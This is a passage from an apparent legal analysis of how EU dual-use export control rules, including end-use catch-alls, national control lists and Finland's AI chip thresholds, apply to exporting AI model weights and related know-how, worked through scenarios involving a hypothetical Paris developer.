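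If she flew to Brazil and gave the same explanation in person, it would not be an export, because she would not be using a voice transmission medium. Unless another French rule applied, the company would have to notify the explanation before a call but not before a meeting, which makes little sense as security policy.

### Moving to a foreign competitor

Taking a job abroad is not an export, because knowledge in a person's memory is neither an electronic file nor an item carried in luggage. An engineer who has moved from Paris to Shanghai is no longer a provider of technical assistance under the Regulation, since she neither lives in the EU nor gives help from there. Article 8 would not apply to her work even if Annex I listed AI models.

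The result changes with the details of the move:

- **She takes a laptop with training code on it.** This is an export, and Article 4 can apply to the code even though it is unlisted.
- **She keeps her home in Paris and works in Shanghai for three months.** She is still a provider, so Article 8 applies if her work relates to a listed item and a use in Article 4.
- **She joins a competitor in Berlin.** No knowledge leaves the EU, so neither the export rules nor Article 8 applies.
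- **She joins a competitor in San Francisco.** Article 8 exempts help given in the United States.

Her nationality does not matter under the Regulation, but it can under national law. According to BAFA, some of the German rules also apply to German citizens who live abroad, so a German colleague who made the same move to Shanghai could still have to notify BAFA before helping a weapons programme. The Paris company may be able to restrict its former employees through contracts and trade-secret law, but these protect its commercial interests, and it can choose not to enforce them.

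### Teaching a visiting researcher

Suppose a doctoral student who lives in Brazil spends a year at the Paris company learning to train large models. The teaching is technical assistance, because the student lives outside the EU and is in Paris only temporarily. In BAFA's view, letting the student read the company's code or use a computer that stores it is also technical assistance. The company still needs no licence under Article 8, because its general model is unlisted.

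In a state that has extended Article 8, the company would have to notify the authority or apply for a licence if it suspected that the student would use the training for a weapons programme. The German rule on teaching visitors within Germany would not apply, because it exempts all unlisted technology. If the student worked on the fine-tuned copy instead, Article 8 could apply throughout the EU, but only in connection with a use in Article 4, so it would not cover learning to use the copy for ordinary security testing.

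Residence can be hard to judge on a long stay. BAFA looks at where someone has the centre of their life. It gives the example of an Iranian citizen who lives in Australia and comes to Germany for a year of doctoral research. Article 8 does not apply to him, because Australia is an exempt country. Under the German rule on teaching visitors, someone also counts as a foreigner if their right to live in Germany is limited to five years or less. If an export control licence is required, a visa does not replace it.

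Universities may be able to rely on the exemptions for public information and basic research, but they have to check each part of a project separately. In another BAFA example, a guest scientist spends four fifths of his time on basic soil research and one fifth improving a listed instrument for that research. The basic research exemption can cover the soil research but not the work on the instrument. Similarly, a student's work on learning theory could be exempt even if their work on listed sonar software is not.

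The authority has to assess the risk before the teaching starts, because it cannot take the knowledge back when the student goes home. A licence for technical assistance must name the end user and its exact location. Naming them is easy when a foreign company sends an employee for training, but much harder when the trainee is a student who has not yet found a job.

### The dispute over controlling know-how

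The main argument for controlling know-how, given by the European Commission, is that someone who gets a controlled machine may be able to copy parts of it, but someone who learns how to make it can produce as many as they want. The comparison only partly works for AI, because anyone who has a model's weights can already copy them at almost no cost. But the Paris weights will lose much of their value when better models appear, and building a successor takes know-how. The argument is therefore strong if the recipient already has enough chips and data, but weak otherwise.

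One objection is that people have a right to move and work within the EU. In 2017, researchers at the German Bundestag examined how far EU law would let Germany license or ban work on weapons abroad by its citizens and residents. They considered the free movement of workers, the freedom of establishment, and whether the treaty exception for military security could justify a restriction. That exception covers arms and war material, so a state could hardly use it to stop an engineer from taking knowledge of chatbots to a company in Helsinki.

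This objection is weak against Article 8, which does not stop anyone from changing jobs and does not apply to help between people who live in the EU. It would be very strong against a rule requiring engineers to get a licence before joining a competitor in another Member State.

The conflict with academic freedom is more immediate, because universities teach people from all over the world. Academic freedom gives researchers no general exemption, but ordinary teaching will rarely need a licence, because specific exemptions exist and the control requires a link to weapons or military uses. The checks still take work, however. Helmholtz-Zentrum Berlin, a research centre quoted in BAFA's leaflet, receives about 3,000 external scientists a year from 35 countries and asks for their nationality when screening them, although Article 8 depends on residence. A broader control could lead cautious institutes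 to reject applicants because of their nationality.

Authorities are also unlikely to discover what one engineer tells another. Recorded know-how is easier to control, because a company can label its training code and data recipes, restrict access to them and log who copies them. It therefore makes more sense to concentrate export controls on those files and cover spoken help only where it serves a weapons programme or a military use of concern.

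Article 8 already treats spoken help in roughly this way, but only for listed items. If the EU added the weights of large models to Annex I, Article 8 would also cover helping a foreign laboratory develop or run its own model of the listed kind for a use named in Article 4. Article 8 would still not require a licence for helping an ordinary commercial competitor in person, however advanced its model was.

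## Testing the end use of unlisted weights under Articles 4 and 5

No entry in Annex I covers the general Paris model, but exporting it can still require a licence because of how the buyer plans to use it. Articles 4 and 5 of the Regulation set out these licence requirements for unlisted items, which are known as catch-all controls. Article 4 deals with weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses, and Article 5 with surveillance tools.

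Article 4 can apply to any dual-use item outside Annex I. The general Paris model qualifies because both civilians and armies can use it to draft contracts and fix code. Article 4's list of uses predates such models, and some of its wording suits machine tools better than weights. BAFA notes in its leaflet *Die neue EU-Dual-Use-Verordnung* (2021) that lawmakers took the list over unchanged from the 2009 regulation.

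### Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons

Article 4(1)(a) covers use "in connection with" chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, at almost any stage from development to storage and dissemination. For missiles that can deliver such weapons, it covers development, production, maintenance and storage.

Weights can meet the end-use test in Article 4 without becoming part of a weapon. If a biological weapons programme uses the model to summarise papers on fermentation or to plan equipment purchases, the model is helping with development, which should be enough. Payroll is a harder case, since paying staff is only loosely connected with developing a weapon, but an official is unlikely to trust a weapons programme to use the model only for payroll.

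This part of Article 4 applies to every destination outside the EU. Article 8 exempts technical assistance to partner countries such as the United States, but Article 4 has no such exemption. If the Paris company knows that an American laboratory wants to use the weights to maintain nuclear warheads, it has to notify the SBDU. The wording also includes detecting and identifying weapons, so read literally it covers exports to a civil defence agency that wants help recognising nerve agents in soil samples. In such cases, the authority can grant a licence or decide, after a notification, that the export does not need one.

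### Military end use in a country under an arms embargo

Article 4(1)(b) covers a "military end-use", but only if the purchasing country or the country of destination is under an arms embargo. The embargo must come from the Council of the EU, the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) or a binding resolution of the UN Security Council.

Germany's economics ministry, the Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Klimaschutz, listed 17 countries whose embargoes count for Article 4(1)(b) in *Runderlass Außenwirtschaft Nr. 2/2023* (2023), including Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The list left out China because the ministry traces the embargo on China to a different kind of EU decision. On this reading, Article 4(1)(b) does not cover a sale of model weights to the Chinese army, even if the army wants to build the model into a drone. Embargoes change, so an exporter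 has to check which ones currently apply.

The European Union gives "military end-use" three meanings:

- "incorporation into military items listed in the military list of Member States"
- "use of production, test or analytical equipment and components therefor" to develop, produce or maintain such items
- "use of any unfinished products in a plant" that produces such items

Incorporation is the easiest of these to apply to weights. A manufacturer that loads the model onto a listed drone to pick out targets has built it into a military item. The EU's military list also includes certain command and intelligence programs, so adding the model to one of those is probably incorporation too. But if staff officers run the model on ordinary office computers to plan supply routes or translate intercepted messages, nobody has built it into anything on the list.

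The wording on equipment fits weights less well. If a tank factory uses the model to help design armour, the use is military in the ordinary sense, but under this wording the weights would also have to count as "analytical equipment" or a component of it. Annex I puts equipment and software in separate groups, which suggests that the drafters had machines in mind. An official could answer that the factory's server is analytical equipment and the weights are a component of it. That argument is stronger for a model installed in a test bench to interpret engine vibrations than for a chatbot that engineers consult.

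If an arms manufacturer fine-tunes general weights and the resulting model ends up in a weapon, that already counts as incorporation, so it adds little to treat the weights as an "unfinished product" as well. That term normally means something like a rough casting that a factory machines into a part, which the general weights resemble in some ways.

| Use in an embargoed country | Is it a military end-use? |
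|---|---|
| Choosing targets on board a listed drone | Yes |
| Working inside listed command software | Probably |
| Interpreting measurements in a test bench for tank engines | Probably, as a component of test equipment |
| Helping engineers design a tank | Doubtful |
| Planning, translating or analysing reports on office computers | No |

Some of the most disputed military uses of AI could therefore fall outside the definition. In his analysis for SIPRI, Brockmann mentions decision support and target selection, with Israel's Lavender system as an example, and finds no clear international norm on which of these uses need strict export controls. If a headquarters in an embargoed country used the Paris model to suggest targets, whether the definition covered that use would depend on whether the surrounding software was on the military list, although the consequences for the people targeted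 would be the same either way.

### Parts for illegally exported military items

Article 4(1)(c) covers unlisted items for use as parts or components of military items that left a Member State without a licence or in breach of one. It applies even without an arms embargo. Suppose someone has smuggled military drones out of France, and their new owner asks the Paris company for a model to replace the navigation software. If software can count as a component, the weights would be for use as one. Model developers will rarely face this case, because few buyers will disclose that their equipment was smuggled.

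### When the authority informs the exporter

An exporter needs a licence once the competent authority has informed it that the items "are or may be intended" for one of these uses. The words "may be" set a low threshold. Article 4 does not require the authority to prove the use or show the exporter its evidence, and an exporter that trusts its customer still needs a licence.

### When the exporter is aware

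An exporter that is aware that its items "are intended" for one of these uses must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. Article 4 sets no deadline for that decision. The authority can also require a licence where items "may be" intended for such a use, which is a lower level of certainty than the one that triggers the exporter's duty.

BAFA takes "aware" to mean positive knowledge, so an exporter is not aware of a weapons use if it only thinks one is possible or carelessly fails to notice it. However, an exporter also counts as aware if it knows of a source from which it could reasonably learn the facts without special effort. For example, a company could hardly claim ignorance if its sales team never opened a project description that the customer had attached to its order.

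It is less clear how actively an exporter must investigate the end use. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) also require positive knowledge, but add that an exporter must have taken steps to learn enough to assess the risk. The Council notes that Article 4 uses the same concept of awareness, but Article 4, unlike Article 5, does not expressly mention the exporter's "due diligence findings". An official could cite recital 7, which describes screening transactions as part of an exporter's compliance programme under the whole Regulation. This gives exporters a good reason to screen customers, but a recital is a weak basis for punishing a company that did not.

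### When the exporter has grounds for suspicion

A Member State may also adopt a national law that requires a licence when the exporter has grounds for suspecting that the items are or may be intended for one of these uses. In the May 2026 note in the Official Journal of the European Union, 16 states report such a law for Article 4 (Belgium only in part) and 11 report none. For cyber-surveillance items under Article 5, 10 states report such a law and 17 report none.

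| Law on suspicion reported for | States |
|---|---|
| Articles 4 and 5 | Bulgaria, Croatia, Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Romania, Slovenia, Sweden, parts of Belgium |
| Article 4 only | Austria, Czech Republic, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg |
| Neither | Cyprus, Estonia, France, Germany, Greece, Malta, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Slovakia, Spain |

The figure of 16 may be slightly too high. Bulgaria reports having such a law, but the provision it cites requires a licence only where the conditions of the Regulation's own articles are met, and does not mention suspicion.

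Suppose a customer asks the Paris company whether the model can calculate how fine droplets of a bacterial culture drift in the wind. The customer might be developing a crop spray or a weapon. The company has grounds for suspicion but no positive knowledge, so Article 4 does not require it to notify the SBDU. A developer in Milan or Stockholm would need a licence in the same situation. The Paris company should still ask the SBDU for advice, because the SBDU may know more about the customer.

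### When another Member State has already acted

A state that requires a licence under Article 4 must tell its customs authorities. It must also give the other Member States and the Commission the relevant details of the item and the end user, unless the information is too sensitive. The other states must give this information due consideration, but their own exporters do not automatically need a licence. If the French licensing authority, the SBDU, stopped a sale from Paris, the customer could try a developer in Berlin, who would be free to sell until the German authority, BAFA, imposed its own licence requirement or the developer learned of the intended use.

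*Implementing the 2021 Recast of the EU Dual-use Regulation* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2021) describes the Commission's proposal to close this gap by making one state's catch-all decision apply throughout the EU, with a right for other states to object. The Council opposed the proposal, and the Regulation does not include it. Industry associations had complained that states interpreted and applied the catch-all controls very differently.

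### Unlisted surveillance tools under Article 5

Article 5 covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights and international humanitarian law, whether or not the destination is under an embargo. The triggers are the same as in Article 4: information from the authority, the exporter's own awareness and, where national law adds it, the exporter's suspicion.

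The main obstacle to applying Article 5 to a general model is the definition of a cyber-surveillance item. The item must be "specially designed" for the covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from computer or telecommunications systems. Any one of these four functions is enough, and a language model can certainly analyse data. But in its guidelines, the Council of the European Union takes "specially designed" to mean that covert surveillance was the main purpose of the item's design, although the item can have other uses. The Commission published the same guidelines as a recommendation in October 2024.

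The general Paris model fails the main-purpose test in the guidelines. The sentence before that test could support a wider reading, because it describes an item as designed for covert surveillance when its technical features are suitable for it and "objectively enable" it. The model might meet that description, since it can sort intercepted messages as easily as insurance claims, but it would also have to pass the main-purpose test.

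An interior ministry might tell the Paris company that it wants the general weights to read opposition politicians' private messages and decide whom to arrest. The company would then know that the use is repressive, but Article 5 would not apply because the model is not a cyber-surveillance item, and Article 4 would not apply because the ministry is not building weapons. If the company fine-tuned a copy on intercepted messages to flag dissidents, that copy could fall under Article 5, or even under a listed surveillance entry.

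A complete system may also qualify as a cyber-surveillance item when its parts do not. Under the guidelines, ordinary cameras in public spaces are excluded, but a whole system combining such equipment with AI could qualify. A company that assembles interception equipment, a database and the Paris model into a product for secret surveillance would have to assess the whole product. The guidelines also tell exporters to consider whether their product could become a component of a harmful system, but the component itself still has to meet the definition.

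Facial recognition is the hardest case. The guidelines accept that software for analysing stored video could qualify if it was specially designed for covert surveillance. In a 2024 analysis for SIPRI, Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta find it hard to see how a system that uses footage from publicly visible cameras could meet the definition. The best reply is that people can see a camera without knowing what happens to the footage. The guidelines partly support this, because they allow surveillance in public spaces to count as covert if the people filmed do not know what the data is used for. A model that secretly compares demonstrators' faces with a police list could therefore come under Article 5, provided its developer designed it for that purpose.

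The definition is narrow because Member States wanted it that way. According to Bromley and Brockmann, the Commission and the European Parliament had proposed a far broader one. Article 5 allows the Commission to publish details of surveillance items that need a licence, but only if every Member State agrees. According to BAFA, a state's silence does not count as agreement.

Bromley and Maletta's SIPRI analysis reports that authorities and exporters had made little use of Article 5 by October 2024, and suggests that exporters were unsure how to apply it. Companies had asked for worked examples while the guidelines were being drafted, but the published version has none. Developers of general models would find it especially useful to have an example of when fine-tuning turns one into a surveillance tool.

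### Selling weights to an institute linked to biological weapons

Suppose the Paris company agrees to sell its general weights to a foreign microbiology institute, which says it wants help with vaccine research. The company finds nothing suspicious. But the SBDU has intelligence linking the institute to a biological weapons programme, and it informs the company that the weights may be intended for that programme.

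From then on, the company needs a licence for the sale. Article 4 applies even though the institute also does real vaccine research, because it covers items intended "in their entirety or in part" for such a use. The SBDU would very likely refuse the licence, and the control would have worked as intended without anyone having to decide how powerful the model is.

The SBDU's notice should list everything in the contract, because if it covers only the weights, the company might still send the inference code and its training documents. Even a notice that lists everything might not cover advice that an engineer gives in person at the institute.

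Timing matters even more, because the company can send the weights within minutes. If the SBDU's notice arrives the next morning, the company needs a licence for any further export to the institute, such as an improved version, but the SBDU cannot get the first copy back. To stop the first export, the SBDU would have to know about the sale in advance. The company had no reason to report it, and SIPRI's Brockmann points out that electronic transfers are much less visible to authorities than shipments of goods.

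### Selling weights to a reseller in an embargoed country

Now suppose the buyer is a commercial reseller in a country under an arms embargo. It plans to install the Paris model for 40 local customers, mostly banks and hospitals. The embargo alone does not create a licence requirement under Article 4, because the company is selling a civil product and a bank's use is not a military end-use. EU sanctions on the country might still prohibit the sale.

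The result depends on what the company knows about the other customers:

- **One customer makes listed military drones and will build the model into them.** If the company knows this, it must notify the SBDU, even if the other 39 customers are harmless.
- **One customer is the defence ministry, which wants translations.** This is probably not a military end-use, so the company has no duty to notify.
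- **The reseller refuses to name its customers.** This is a warning sign but not positive knowledge, so in France the refusal alone creates no duty. The SBDU could still inform the company that the weights may be intended for a military end-use.
- **The reseller will deliver the model to an arms manufacturer in another country.** Article 4(1)(b) can still apply if that country is not under an embargo, because the purchasing country is.

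The Council's guidelines on surveillance items recommend checking distributors and resellers as well as end users, and asking how they intend to use the product. The Paris company would be wise to do the same. It could ask for a customer list and an end-use statement, and forbid resale to anyone not on the list. The contract would give the company a claim against a reseller that broke these terms, but not a way to retrieve the weights.

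A reseller of model weights can keep the file and sell another copy to a drone manufacturer that did not exist when the weights left Paris. A reseller of machine tools has the same incentive to sell to a weapons factory but can sell each machine only once. Article 4 applies to the proposed export and the use intended at that time. If the exporter neither knew of nor suspected a military use then, a later military sale does not make its export unlawful, and the Regulation does not cover the resale.

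### How well end-use controls fit general models

The catch-all control has advantages for AI. It needs no definition of a model and no threshold for parameters or training compute. It covers a small biology model as easily as the Paris company's large one, and it does not restrict the sale to a Canadian insurer. An authority that learns of a dangerous buyer can act the same day, without waiting for states in the Wassenaar Arrangement to agree on a list entry. If the danger comes from a few known weapons programmes, the catch-all works better than requiring a licence for every export of a large model.

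An end-use test works badly when nobody can know the use in advance. Missile-grade steel has few plausible uses, and an official can ask the buyer which one is intended. A buyer of the Paris weights may not know what its own staff will use them for next year. It can also change how it uses them without ordering anything new, because the weights do not run out, whereas a weapons programme that needs more steel has to go back to the supplier.

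Brockmann, writing for SIPRI, suggests expanding military end-use controls to certain high-risk destinations and end users. This would suit general models better than the present definition, because establishing that a buyer belongs to an army is much easier than predicting whether the army will use a model for translation or targeting. It could also cover a country like China, which the German reading of the embargo condition leaves out. But many ordinary sales to universities and public bodies in those countries would then need checking, and an army could still get the weights through a civilian buyer. National security powers outside Article 4 may let a government stop some of these sales, but only if it learns of them before the company sends the weights.

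## Using national control lists under Articles 9 and 10

Article 9 of the Regulation lets a Member State impose its own licence requirement on exports of an item not listed in Annex I, even if the buyer has no link to weapons or surveillance. Article 10 lets other Member States make limited use of those national controls. A government that wanted to control model weights without waiting for the rest of the EU would most likely start with Article 9.

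### How a state adopts its own control

Under Article 9, a member state may prohibit exports of an unlisted dual-use item, or require a licence for them, on grounds of public security or human rights. Bromley and Maletta's *Developments in the European Union's dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that lawmakers added the prevention of acts of terrorism to the public security ground in the 2021 text. Commercial advantage is not a permitted ground, so France could not list weights just to keep French developers ahead of foreign ones. But public security is a broad term, and a government could usually connect a powerful model to it.

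The procedure has three steps:

1. The state adopts a measure under its own law, such as a ministerial order. It does not need approval from the Commission or the other states.
2. It notifies the Commission and the other Member States without delay and gives its reasons.
3. The Commission publishes the measure in the Official Journal, and publishes a separate compilation of national control lists.

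A national control list can bind exporters in the state that adopted it before the Commission publishes the list. Unless an entry provides otherwise, the list covers exports to every destination outside the EU customs territory, and Annex I's definitions and general notes apply to it, as Global Sanctions explains. Under those notes, a national entry for weights would exempt weights that are already public. The entry would also need to cover weights explicitly, because Annex I's definitions of software and technology leave their coverage in doubt.

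### What Article 10 lets other states do

Once the Commission has published a national list, another state may require a licence for an item on it, but only if its authority has informed the exporter that the item is or may be intended for a use of concern for public security or human rights. Bromley and Maletta call these "transmissible controls", though they do not apply automatically. In *European Commission publishes compilation of national export control lists*, Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs describes a national list as concerning exports from the state that adopted it. An exporter in another state does not have to follow the list if it has received no notice.

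Article 10 also does not require exporters to notify the authorities, as Articles 4 and 5 do. A French list would not require a developer in Berlin that knew of a customer's worrying plans to tell BAFA about them.

On the other hand, Article 10 covers more uses than Article 4. For example, neither Article 4 nor Article 5 covers the sale of a general model to an interior ministry that wants to read opposition politicians' messages, even though that use raises human rights concerns. If one state had listed the weights, any other state could require its own developers to get a licence before selling them to that ministry.

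Publication can take months. Spain adopted its first list in May 2023 and the Netherlands in June, but the Commission did not publish a compilation until 20 October, according to the University of Liège (2023). Until then, no other state could use Article 10 for those items.

### What states have listed

In the May 2026 note in the Official Journal of the European Union, 19 of the 27 Member States report measures under Article 9. Ten of them report only a general power to control unlisted items. The other nine report controls on particular items:

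| State | Main items | What a model developer should check |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | High-performance chips, computers that contain them, related technology | Servers and know-how |
| Germany | Quantum computers, chipmaking tools, low-temperature electronics, interception centres | A model built for an interception centre |
| Spain | Quantum computers, chipmaking tools, 3D printers for explosives, interception systems | A model built for an interception system |
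| France | Quantum computers, equipment for advanced electronics, some helicopters, tear gas | A model built for chip design or production |
| Netherlands | Chipmaking equipment with its software and technology | A model built to run a listed machine |
| Latvia | Weapon sights, aircraft parts, hacking software for intelligence services | A model fine-tuned for breaking into computers |
| Lithuania | Electronics, machinery and other goods leaving by road | A server with a model on it |
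| Italy | Small aircraft engines bound for four countries | Nothing |
| Sweden | Items in an annex to its dual-use ordinance | The annex itself |

Neither the entries printed in the note nor Finland's list mentions model weights. The note cites the French, Dutch and Swedish measures without printing their entries, so developers in those countries have to check the national texts. The main French text to check is the order of 2 February 2024 on quantum computers and advanced electronics, which the government amended in March 2025.

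Latvia's entry 10D901 could apply to the Paris company's fine-tuned copy if the company had a Latvian subsidiary. The entry covers software developed for intelligence services and specially designed to covertly extract, destroy or change information in computers. A copy made for an intelligence service and exported from Riga might meet both conditions, but a copy made for security testing would not meet the first.

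The German and Spanish entries for interception software could cover a model that sorts calls and messages inside a police monitoring centre, though the German entry does not apply to exports to partner countries such as the United States and Japan. Lithuania's control on computers was written for goods and fits files badly. It bans exports of computers through the country's road crossings with non-EU states, which would prohibit driving a server holding the weights into Belarus but not sending the same weights over the internet.

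According to Global Sanctions, only Spain, the Netherlands and Finland contributed to the July 2026 compilation, so it is uncertain whether other states could use Article 10 for items on the German list. That list appears in the May note, which is also a publication under Article 9, but the compilation is the document the Commission issues for this purpose. A government planning to list weights should ensure that the compilation includes its list.

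### Finland's entries for AI chips

Finland's list comes closest to AI. Most of its original entries now have counterparts in Annex I, but the Official Journal note records four that still apply, at least in part:

- **3A901.c:** chips above two thresholds, for computing and for data transfer
- **4A902:** computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain at least one such chip
- **3E901:** technology for developing or producing the chips
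- **4E902:** technology for developing, producing or using the computers

The thresholds are in the annex to Finland's *Act on the Export Control of Dual-Use Items* (2024). A chip must be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips and devices, not counting volatile memory. It must also have a "total processing performance" of at least 6,000. An exporter calculates this figure by multiplying the number of operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The act gives the example of a chip with two processors, each performing 200 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

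2 × 200 × 16 = 6,400

That chip exceeds the computing threshold. If it ran twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, the result would be the same, so a manufacturer cannot get below the threshold just by advertising the chip's speed on shorter numbers. This measure suits AI chips much better than the "adjusted peak performance" in Annex I's older computer entry.

With better code, each chip that trained the Paris model performed 600 trillion useful operations per second. If those were 16-bit operations, each chip has a total processing performance of at least 9,600. Exporting a server with even one of these chips from Finland to a non-EU country would then require a Finnish licence, provided the chip also met the transfer threshold and Annex I did not already cover the server.

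One definition in Finland's list describes small computing units that contain "zero or more modifiable weights", and the exporter counts each weight as an input when calculating the chip's speed. But the entry controls the chip, not a file of weights that someone could load onto it.

Training know-how is harder to classify, because 4E902 covers technology for the "use" of a listed computer. The same question arises under 4E001 in Annex I, but Finland's technical notes make it easier to answer. They base a chip's speed on its theoretical maximum with all units running at once, using the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure. Neither training code nor weights can raise that figure, so neither is "required" for the performance that puts the computer on the list.

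A developer that is still unsure can ask the Finnish ministry to decide formally whether an item is on the EU or the national list. A decision on model weights would be very useful to other developers, even though it would not bind authorities elsewhere.

Annex I now has its own entry for AI chips, 3A501.a.16, with different wording. Exporters must use the EU number for chips that this entry covers, and the Finnish number applies only to chips it misses, according to *Update to EU control list of dual-use items enters into force*, from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs. The Finnish entries may soon be removed. The ministry's *Public consultation begins on amendments to legislation on export control of dual-use items* describes a June 2026 draft bill that would remove items already listed at EU level and add two entries for unmanned aircraft and their navigation systems. The ministry's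 *Export Control News* (2026) reports that the government sent its bill to Parliament on 5 November. The final wording of the navigation entry may matter to developers of models that steer drones.

### Stopping a single transfer without a list entry

Some governments can also act against one export without listing anything. The German and Finnish powers are the clearest examples.

| | Germany, Section 6 of the Foreign Trade and Payments Act | Finland, Section 6 of Act 500/2024 |
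|---|---|---|
| What the government can do | Restrict transactions and other actions, or order someone to act | Require a licence for an export |
| Test | A danger in an individual case to interests such as essential security, foreign relations or public order | The item is or may be intended for a use that "significantly endangers" public or national security |
| Limited to exports? | No | Yes |

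These powers could fill some of the gaps left by Article 4. Suppose a foreign army wants to run a general model on office computers to suggest targets, and its country is not under an arms embargo that counts under Article 4. Finland could require a licence if it judged that this use significantly endangered its security. Germany could restrict the sale, and because its power includes orders to act, it might also order the developer to close an account or delete a copy held abroad.

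The Finnish clause fits the interior ministry case less well, because it does not mention human rights, and repression in a distant country can be severe without endangering Finland. In Luxembourg, anyone who knows or suspects that exporting an unlisted dual-use item is likely to affect security or human rights must inform the government, which then decides whether a licence is necessary. A Luxembourg developer would therefore have to report the interior ministry's order, whereas Articles 4 and 5 would not require the Paris company to do so.

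Germany also has a narrower control for civil nuclear plants in nine countries, including Jordan and Pakistan. If a Berlin developer knows that a power company in Jordan will use its general model to help run a reactor, the developer must notify BAFA, even if nobody suspects a weapons programme.

In Finland, an exporter must comply with such a decision, or with a notice under Article 10, even while challenging it in court, unless the court orders otherwise. This rule matters more for files than for machines, because a developer that could export during an appeal would have plenty of time to send the weights.

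The German and Finnish powers cannot replace a list, because the government can only stop a planned transfer it knows about, while a list requires the exporter to apply for authorisation first. France reports that Decree No 2010-292 gives it a general power to restrict exports of unlisted items on the Article 9 grounds. The Paris company should ask the SBDU whether ministers could use that power against a single sale.

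### If France listed closed weights

Suppose France adopts an order on public security grounds that covers the Paris company's closed weights and exempts no destination. Once the order took effect, the company would need a licence for every export of the weights from France, even to a harmless buyer. EU general export authorisations would not help, because they cover only items in Annex I. France could issue a national general authorisation for low-risk destinations, and it already has eight for other exports.

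A developer in Berlin with a similar model would be in a very different position:

| Planned export | Paris company | Berlin developer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights to a Canadian insurer | Licence | No licence |
| Backup on the developer's own server in Norway | Licence | No licence |
| Weights to an interior ministry that wants to read opposition messages | Licence | Licence only after BAFA informs the developer |

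For the third sale, BAFA would have to wait until the Commission had published the French list, find out what the ministry intended and inform the developer, all before the developer sent the file. BAFA would also depend on the French definition. If France had set a size threshold just above the German model's size, Article 10 would not apply to it.

France could make its order less burdensome by limiting it to certain destinations, as Italy did for aircraft engines. A list of only a few countries would exempt the Canadian sale and the Norwegian backup, but a buyer in a listed country could look for a reseller in an unlisted one.

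### Moving the file to another Member State first

The Paris company could try to avoid the French order by first copying its weights to a server in Frankfurt, since that transfer is not an export. If the order covers only exports from France, the company could then send the weights from Frankfurt to Brazil without a French licence. Germany has not listed weights, so it would have to use Article 10 or one of its other powers before the second transfer. At 10 gigabits per second, the two transfers would take about 22 minutes in total.

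The best defence against exporters routing items through another member state is to require a licence for the transfer to that state. Article 11 allows this if the company or the authority already knows that the final destination is outside the EU, and the requirement can cover items on a state's own list. In the Official Journal note, 14 states report such a rule, including Germany, Finland and, in part, Belgium. France is among the 13 that do not report one. A developer in Berlin could therefore need a licence to send nationally listed weights to Paris on their way to Brazil, while a developer in Paris could send them to Berlin without one.

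If France listed weights, it should adopt an Article 11 rule at the same time. The rule would not stop every export routed through another member state. If a company copied its weights to Frankfurt as a routine backup and found a Brazilian customer a month later, the rule would not cover the copy, because the company did not know the final destination when it made the copy.

France could also write its order to cover French companies wherever they keep their files. That would suit electronic transfers better, since the managers who decide to send the weights are still in Paris, but it would raise the question of how far a national list can govern exports from another Member State. Finland's list applies to exports from Finland. Exporters usually apply to the authority where they are established, but Finland departs from this rule, so a Paris company exporting a nationally listed item from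 Helsinki would apply to the Finnish ministry.

### Consultation on draft lists

A state planning a list can first consult the others under Recommendation (EU) 2025/683. The Council of the European Union's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on coordination of national control lists* (2025) sets out the procedure. The state would inform the Commission and the other Member States of the risk it has identified and the controls it is considering, if possible with the controls' likely effect on EU companies. It would then share a written draft, and the others may comment on it.

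Very little of this is compulsory. The phrase "on a voluntary basis" appears in eight of the annex's fifteen points. A state that receives comments should consider them but may still adopt the list. The discussions are confidential, so a developer might not learn that they concern its model unless its government asks for its views.

The annex also recommends objective technical parameters and, where relevant, the same scope as proposals in the international regimes. For chips, Finland could use established measures of speed and data transfer, but a state drafting an entry for weights would have far fewer such measures to draw on. Its most useful step might be to coordinate with states that see the same risk. The annex recommends that such states aim to adopt and notify their lists at the same time, which would leave developers fewer places to move a file.

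### National freedom or a common market

The case for national lists is that they avoid the need for consensus among states, which can take years to reach. Bromley and Maletta report that states had discussed controls on 3D printers for explosives and propellants since 2014 without adopting any, partly because the technology changed quickly and suitable technical parameters were hard to find. Talks on quantum computers stalled over definitions, and the United States said in December 2023 that Russia had vetoed a proposal. Controls on AI models could face all of these obstacles.

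A national list can also improve a state's access to technology. According to *United States liberalises export of high technology products to Finland*, from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, the United States made Finland eligible for easier rules on some US high-technology exports two days after Finland's act took effect in September 2024. Most of Finland's list moved into Annex I after 14 months, so a national list need not divide the market for long.

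The objection to national control lists is that companies in one market face different rules for the same product. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the Netherlands, France, Spain and Italy are among the countries that introduced their own controls within two years. Even Finland's ministry, which administers such a list, argues that uniform EU controls are more effective and transparent and keep competition fair.

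This objection is more serious when production can move easily. The Dutch list works well because ASML, the world's largest maker of advanced chipmaking equipment, is a Dutch company and cannot move its factories to avoid a licence. If the Netherlands refuses a licence for one of ASML's most advanced machines, the buyer cannot get an equivalent elsewhere in the EU. But if France refused a licence for the Paris company's weights, the buyer could turn to a developer in Berlin, and the company could train its next model in another Member State. A French list would still let officials examine sales they do not see now, and it would let other states use Article 10. But unless the other states where large developers work adopted similar lists, it would mostly restrict companies that chose to keep their weights in France.

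## Getting an AI entry into Annex I: who decides and why none exists

A national list binds exporters in only one Member State. To control weights throughout the EU, the Commission would normally have to add them to Annex I, but it cannot do this on its own. Governments first agree on most entries in an international group, and Article 17 of the Regulation requires the Commission's changes to Annex I to conform to such commitments.

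### The normal route through the Wassenaar Arrangement

A proposal on AI models would most naturally start in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which already covers computers, electronics and information security. An entry then reaches Annex I in five steps:

1. A participating state drafts an entry, including any technical thresholds.
2. Experts from the other participating states, of which there are about 40, discuss the draft during the year.
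3. The states adopt the entry at their annual meeting, usually in December, provided that none of them objects.
4. The Commission consults national experts and adopts a delegated act that copies the entry into Annex I.
5. The European Parliament and the Council have two months to object. If neither does, the act takes effect after publication.

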